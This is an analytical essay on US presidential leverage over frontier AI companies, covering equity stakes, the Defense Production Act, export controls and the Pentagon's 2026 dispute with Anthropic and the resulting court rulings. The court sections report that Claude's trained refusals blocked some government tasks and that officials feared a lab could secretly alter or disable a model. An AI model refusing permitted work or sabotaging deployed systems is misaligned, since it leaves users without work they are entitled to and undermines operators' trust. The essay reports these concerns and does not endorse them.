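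Open weights are also of little use without chips. A user with a laptop can't match an agency that runs a million copies of a model, and China is short of chips too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because of American export controls. It also estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. American officials evidently can't control where every chip goes, but the smuggling was too small to change who leads.

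### Private ownership as a check

The best reply to the first premise is that the models and computers in America belong to private companies, not to the president. These companies have different shareholders and compete fiercely, and a president can't simply confiscate their property. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them. A president who wanted sole control of frontier AI would have to subdue at least five companies, each with well-funded lawyers and customers who would notice. The labs also sell their models widely (OpenAI alone has around a billion users), so a president's opponents can use much the same AI as the president.

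This is a good argument against exclusive control but a weak one against ordinary access. A president who wants to automate a department needs only one willing seller, and competition makes one easier to find, because a rival can take the contract if a lab refuses to allow some use of its model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested this in 2026. Private ownership would therefore do little to stop the model of the president's preferences that Rozenshtein describes, which any of several companies could supply, but would make it much harder to monopolise the best hacking tools.

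Ownership also protects the companies only while the government stays out of it, and since 2025 the government has been buying in.

### Washington as a shareholder

In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which gave it 9.9 per cent of the company and made it the largest single shareholder (Klaassen, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, 2026). Much of the money was grants that the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law that Joe Biden signed in 2022. By July 2026 the government had made 30 such deals worth about $26.7 billion, and its Intel shares had risen in value to $42 billion, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Fortune found no consolidated public list of the holdings. In November Klaassen counted stakes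 in 40 companies, in industries from critical minerals to quantum computers.

The US government has owned companies before. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the Obama administration held about 60 per cent of it, and the Treasury sold the last of its shares in 2013. Klaassen objects to the new stakes because they aren't rescues and the government has no plan for selling them.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later, on 5 June, President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. In that version, OpenAI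 would donate shares to a fund, which would share the profits with the public. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes pressure on Trump from his own supporters, many of whom distrust the AI companies.

Trump was still pursuing government stakes in AI companies on 22 June, according to Hale (2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give the government 5 per cent of its equity (summarised in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Four days later PYMNTS reported that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). No frontier lab is known to have given the government shares since then. The government's largest holding in the AI industry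 is still its stake in Intel, which makes chips and doesn't build frontier models.

Some people in both parties want to go further. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the stakes, points out that some congressional Republicans have tried to write them into law. It also warns that Republicans who kept quiet about Trump's purchases will find it hard to object to the ones Sanders wants. A Democratic president could inherit whatever this administration acquires.

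### Which shares carry control

A share usually gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote on board members and mergers. Companies can separate these rights and add others, such as a veto over particular decisions or access to confidential information, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much power it brings.

The government's stake in Intel is large but gives it fairly little control. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special access to information, and would vote with the board on nearly everything. The government has more control over U.S. Steel through a single "golden share", a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025. The share carries no claim on profits, but U.S. Steel needs the holder's consent to close certain plants, move jobs abroad or leave Pittsburgh. The company's charter gives these powers to Trump by name while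 he is president and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary threatened to use the share.

A golden share in an AI lab could let a president veto the release of a model or the choice of a customer. A government fund holding 5 per cent of the ordinary shares would receive money but very few votes, and Congress could remove those by giving the fund non-voting shares. If the fund did vote, the president would probably control its votes, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress may be unable to protect the fund's managers from dismissal.

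Founders have also made several labs almost impossible to take over by buying shares. Anthropic's October filing creates five classes of stock and offers the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Dario Amodei and his six co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so the government would still be outvoted if it bought every share on offer. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, Webull reports.

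A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust's members have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust until enough founders have left, when the trust would take over.

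Seven founders with a majority can block a hostile purchase of the company and refuse a president without fear that shareholders will replace them. But a president who wants the company's cooperation has to persuade or frighten only those seven people, and they could give the government far more than any investor could buy.

The government can apply that pressure without owning shares. In March 2009, months before the government became General Motors' majority owner, the Obama administration made the company's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign as a condition of further loans. In July 2026 the Cato Institute listed the decisions that Trump makes company by company, including contracts, tariffs, export licences, merger approvals and permits. AI labs and the cloud companies that rent them computers depend on several of these decisions.

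## Legal powers to compel AI companies

A president can also give orders to AI companies, mainly under three laws. The Defense Production Act lets the president require a lab to supply the government. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 mostly let the president stop a lab from supplying others.

| Power | What the president can order | Finding required | Maximum criminal penalty |
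|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Accept government orders, fill them first, or share out scarce goods | The order promotes the national defence | $10,000 and one year in prison |
| DPA, Title VII | Hand over reports and records, or testify | The executive needs the information to administer the act | $10,000 and one year in prison |
| Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freeze or forbid dealings in property with a foreign interest | A declared emergency over an unusual threat, largely from abroad | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
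| Export Control Reform Act | Get a licence before exporting listed items | National security or foreign policy reasons, with no emergency needed | $1 million and 20 years in prison |

A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company the size of OpenAI, but individual executives would serve any prison sentence. The government can also ask a judge to enforce a Defense Production Act (DPA) order directly.

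### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises Title I as the power to make companies accept federal contracts and prioritise them. The government attaches a rating to an order, and the supplier must fill that order before any unrated one. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order to Anthropic could reach the cloud companies that rent it computers.

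The Pentagon routinely uses priority ratings under the Defense Production Act for software as well as weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, treats this part of the law as settled. For AI, a rating would move the government to the front of the queue for a product that everyone else could also buy.

Title I also contains a broader power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks the national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used it since, so judges have had few chances to define its limits.

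A president who wanted exclusive access to AI might use allocation powers to steer chips and data centres to one favoured lab and leave its rivals short. To control the supply of a material throughout the civilian market, he would first have to find that it was scarce and essential to defence, and that the military couldn't get enough without seriously disrupting ordinary supply. Advanced chips could plausibly meet that test, but a trained model would be less likely to, since a lab can copy it at almost no cost.

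The Defense Production Act (DPA) defines national defence broadly enough to include energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used that breadth. Biden invoked the act for baby formula and clean energy. Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026 (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026) and for oil in October (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In a Cato Institute essay, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that the act has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

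The Defense Production Act still has limits. Its priority power excludes employment contracts, so a president couldn't use it to stop a researcher from resigning. The original act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

### In force until 11 December

As of 5 December 2026 the DPA is in force, but its main powers expire on 11 December unless Congress renews them. Congress has recently been renewing the act for a few months at a time. It lapsed in October 2025, and a law passed that November revived it until 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September, and a stopgap funding law passed in early September extended it to 11 December. The stopgap passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New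 Defense Production Starts*, but members were voting to keep the whole government open, so the margins are weak evidence of their views on the DPA.

Another stopgap is likely. The White House has reportedly suggested one lasting until 31 March, and some Democrats want it to end in February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If Congress does as it has done recently, the stopgap will also extend the DPA. A separate bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the DPA for five years.

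If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the president would lose the Title I powers and the power to demand information. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, including those on foreign investment and on voluntary agreements between companies, but none of them would let a president commandeer an AI model. Congress could also use each renewal to limit how presidents may use the act on AI.

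### Reporting duties, then threats

Biden was the first president to use the DPA on frontier AI. His October 2023 executive order relied on Title VII to make developers report any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and give the government their safety test results. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported at the end of January 2024 that the companies would begin reporting. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

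Republicans called the reporting duties overreach, and Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can therefore create such duties, and a successor can remove them, without a vote in Congress.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, a far more coercive power than the one Biden had used. No president is publicly known to have used Title I to override a frontier lab's terms. On 29 September the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, which Vice President JD Vance presented as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

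### Emergency powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. A president could use it to block a lab's sales to foreign customers, but not to an American newspaper or state government.

The wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act leaves some room for a more aggressive reading. It lets the president "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury interprets "interest" very broadly, and several labs have foreign investors, so an administration could argue that the act covers the labs themselves. But judges who accepted broad readings mostly did so when the government froze the assets of groups it linked to terrorism, and making a healthy American company deliver a product would be new. The Supreme Court's ruling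 against tariffs under the act suggests that judges would be wary. Congress also exempted informational materials, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

The executive branch can impose export controls without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department keeps a list of items that companies may not send abroad without a licence, and in October 2022 the Biden administration added advanced AI chips. In January 2025 it added the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind that rule. Revealing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. If Commerce applied this principle to weights, a lab might need the government's permission to let some of its foreign researchers work on its models.

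The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it did in April 2025 with a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and critics argued that the payments were such a tax, but a company that wants a licence has little reason to sue over what it pays for one.

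Companies would have difficulty challenging export decisions in court, because Congress exempted them from the ordinary route for challenging federal agencies. That leaves mostly constitutional claims, one of which might rest on free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unclear whether that protection extends to a model's weights, which people do not read.

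### A worked case: supply the model without its limits

Suppose a president orders a lab to provide its best model to a federal agency without the limits that other customers accept, such as a ban on mass surveillance. Some of those limits are promises in the contract not to use the model in certain ways. Others are in the model itself, which the lab trained to refuse certain requests.

If the order changed only the contract terms, the two sides would dispute what counts as the product. The government would argue that it wants the same model, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. The lab would argue that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted model. That argument would be weaker if the lab had waived the restrictions for another customer.

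The Defense Production Act doesn't clearly let the government order something a company doesn't sell. Baker reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency think it does. He disagrees, and believes Congress would have had to state such a power plainly in the law. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him. They normally let companies refuse a rated order for an item they don't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet their usual terms of sale. Companies may also generally refuse to sell something they make only for their own use, which could protect a model that a lab has not released. But the Commerce Department, whose secretary reports to the president, can override all these exceptions.

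The government could avoid some of these problems by using the allocation power, which allows the president to set conditions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open, but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. However, under the major questions doctrine, judges have grown suspicious of officials who find vast powers in vague laws. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert, Dodge, who pointed out that no government had ever used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service.

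Retraining the model to remove its refusals would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" covers developing a critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that contains no power to compel production, so a president using the DPA would start from a stronger position. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might be reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its product.

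Many labs also run separate filters that block dangerous requests before they reach the model. An order to switch off a filter would fall between the two cases, because it would change what the customer receives without requiring the lab to build anything.

A lab could also object on free-speech grounds. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, forcing a lab to retrain it could mean making the lab express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this goes. The government could reply that it is buying a tool for its own offices and isn't asking the lab to say anything to the public. This reply seems strongest when the order changes only the contract.

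The lab could probably use its property rights to get compensation, but not to stop the order. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. A model's weights would probably qualify. But judges generally won't block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, and under the Defense Production Act the government would be paying for the service anyway.

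Bullock expects a lab that received such an order to comply under protest to avoid criminal penalties, and to immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within days, but the agency would have the model until then.

### The steel mills and Justice Jackson's three categories

If the DPA didn't cover the order, the president would need another source of power. Harry Truman faced this problem in 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike and he feared that the army in Korea would run short of weapons. On 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills, which the companies' managers kept running on the government's behalf. At the time, the DPA allowed the government to requisition property, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the law's conditions. It relied instead on the president's constitutional powers, including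 his command of the armed forces.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June 1952, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes but decided against it. After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike.

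Later courts have relied more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had defended an earlier factory seizure as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president who acts with Congress's approval has the most power. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances. A president who defies the will of Congress has the least power, and can win only if the Constitution gives him alone control of the matter.

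An order that only gave the government priority over other customers would fall in the first category. So would an order to drop the contractual limits, if judges accepted the broad reading of the allocation power. The lab would therefore be in a weaker position than the steel companies were, because this president, unlike Truman, could rely on a statute, and a very broadly worded one.

The power to compel retraining is more doubtful. If the DPA didn't authorise it, the lab would argue that the order fell in the third category, since Congress has renewed the act more than fifty times without clearly adding a power to redesign products. The government would reply that Congress's silence isn't a prohibition and that the order fell in the second category, where a war or a serious cyberattack could help its case.

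Seizing the weights would be closest to what Truman did, and Congress has since let the DPA's requisition power expire. However, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. That section applies to goods that Congress has authorised solely for the armed forces, so it is a poor fit for a general-purpose chatbot, but a version built for the Pentagon might qualify.

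*Youngstown* also worked because the steel mills were easy to give back. Truman returned them after 55 days, but an agency that copied a model's weights could use them during the lawsuit and keep a copy afterward. A judge could order the agency to delete every copy, but would have to rely on the executive's word that it had done so.

### Leverage without an order

A president may get what he wants without testing these legal powers. Baker observes that a possible legal power is sometimes enough leverage. Rozenshtein thinks uncertainty about the Defense Production Act may be useful to the government, because a threat only has to be credible enough to change a company's behaviour.

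A dispute at Nvidia in November 2026 may be an example. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* summarises a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders considered invoking the DPA to press Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The act gives a president no say over who runs a private company, but an administration official told the Washington Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the department's leaders had made any such proposal.

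Huang got his job back. Vance had spoken with him privately and helped assure the directors that the administration didn't consider him a national security threat. The evidence doesn't show that the DPA played any part in the board's decision.

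## Federal contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government also buys from AI companies, and it can attach conditions to its contracts without a new law from Congress. Federal agencies spend roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, more than half of it through the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In February 2026 it tried to shut Anthropic out of federal business after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude.

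### How a customer gains leverage

These agreements are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. Yet the company estimated that losing its work with federal agencies and military contractors would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Most of that loss would have come through private firms, because companies that supply the military also buy AI for their own work, and few would risk a defence contract to keep using a particular chatbot.

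Suppliers also put a lot of work into getting permission to sell to the government. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and a defense secretary can quickly make that clearance worthless.

Presidents of both parties have used contracts to make policy. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in hiring. In 2021 Joe Biden ordered them to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, but judges blocked the order. In July 2025 Trump issued an order against what he called "woke AI", directing agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A vendor that breaks those terms may have to pay for the removal of its model. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed terms that would let the government use a vendor's AI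 for any lawful purpose.

Conditions like these could also affect ordinary users if a lab decided that maintaining a separate government version was too much trouble. Anthropic has sold national security agencies separate "Claude Gov" models, which have fewer restrictions than its public models.

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers much as a private company does. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it held that officials generally can't cancel a contract to punish the contractor for speaking about public matters. In such cases, judges weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's need to get its work done.

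### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, without limits set by the company. The order appears in his memorandum under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

The clause matters most where the law is permissive. Federal agencies have bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable AI model could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them, and a defense secretary can rewrite the policy.

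The clause also leaves the executive branch's lawyers to decide, at least at first, what is lawful. A company that can't see how the military uses its model will rarely know whether it would have agreed with their decisions.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than the public's. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

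In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

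The argument also became public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to a later statement by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

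These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the other implies that its product is essential. Hegseth's defenders could answer that the danger lay in the company's control over Claude, which either step would have ended. That explains why he wanted different terms, but not why he thought a company he was ready to force to work for the military might sabotage it, which is the risk the supply chain laws address.

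Amodei refused the terms in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to them.

### The bans

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

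Read literally, Hegseth's order covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and also rent Anthropic the computers that Claude runs on. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the order, but Hegseth had still not withdrawn it after six months.

Civilian agencies complied within hours or days. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Officials can move very fast when an order only requires them to switch off software, although Rozenshtein's argument about AI starts from the slowness of the federal bureaucracy.

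The justification came after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the notice that day but didn't see the determination behind it until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

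### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions in two courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, first enacted in 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. Congress allowed challenges under section 4713 only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, heard the case under section 3252.

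According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly designated a company under section 3252, and its only public use of the 2018 act had been against the software company Acronis in 2025.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
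| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why officials acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | No chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2–1 |

Lin, a Biden appointee, found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and she relied heavily on their own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. But it also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract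 said, which implied that accepting the terms wouldn't have removed the risk.

She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the statute. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, but by the summer the government no longer defended that claim. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. The government also skipped required steps. Regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the assessment himself.

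Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using a supplier's products, but she held that this order was illegal retaliation. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, because it may choose any vendor.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted much of what Lin had rejected. He pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also said that a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. In his view, the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, and it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term,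 not because the company supported AI regulation.

Such incidents look less serious in Lin's account. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Michael told Lin that the overseas dispute began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the operation in a conversation with a software vendor. Before the bans, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

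Katsas's argument about the restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model is stronger. Nobody can fully predict when a model will refuse a request, and a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. But other labs also train their models to refuse some requests, so this doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson and Trump appointed the other two judges, so the panel didn't split along party lines.

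### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern separate designations under separate laws, and neither court could overturn the other's ruling. Section 4713 refers to "any person", which covers a domestic company that nobody regards as an enemy more easily than the other law's "an adversary" does. Section 4713 also lists the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and it allows an agency head to delay notice when there is an urgent national security need. Lin was also judging other actions, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott.

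The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but not from using it elsewhere. The civilian agencies that Lin's ruling covers can't enforce Trump's ban.

The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. Both considered the same week of events and the same officials, but disagreed about why those officials acted and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

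On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's discussions point to a narrower set of threats.

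The petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Lin first blocked the bans on 26 March, and in April the government appealed the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final ruling in August. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with her about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit keeps its ruling, the Supreme Court will have a good reason to step in.

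### The case for the Pentagon

Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies that sell missiles don't normally choose the targets, and a military would be harder to command if each supplier forbade different uses. No commander would want to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of an attack, but Michael said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

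Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of its technology. The critics in Lawfare, who thought the designation illegal, agreed that Claude gave some cause for concern about the vendor's reliability.

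The case for civilian control is a strong argument for taking the contract elsewhere, but a weak one for telling the rest of the economy to stop dealing with Anthropic. The company had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could do so. According to Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, the Pentagon passed over the ordinary ways of ending a supplier relationship. The case for civilian control also depends on Congress and the courts restraining the president, and a company's refusal matters most when they don't.

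### Who took the work and what it cost Anthropic

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It also said it would run its own safety systems. A few days later, after criticism, it tightened the wording on surveillance. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work earlier in the week of the ban.

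If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted limits similar to those it had just punished Anthropic for keeping. But much of OpenAI's wording referred to existing laws and policies, so it gives less protection if officials change a policy or reinterpret a law. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

The cost to Anthropic is harder to measure, because Lin's March order blocked most of the measures within a month. Before then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the designation, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue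 and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight, because the growth came while her order protected the company.

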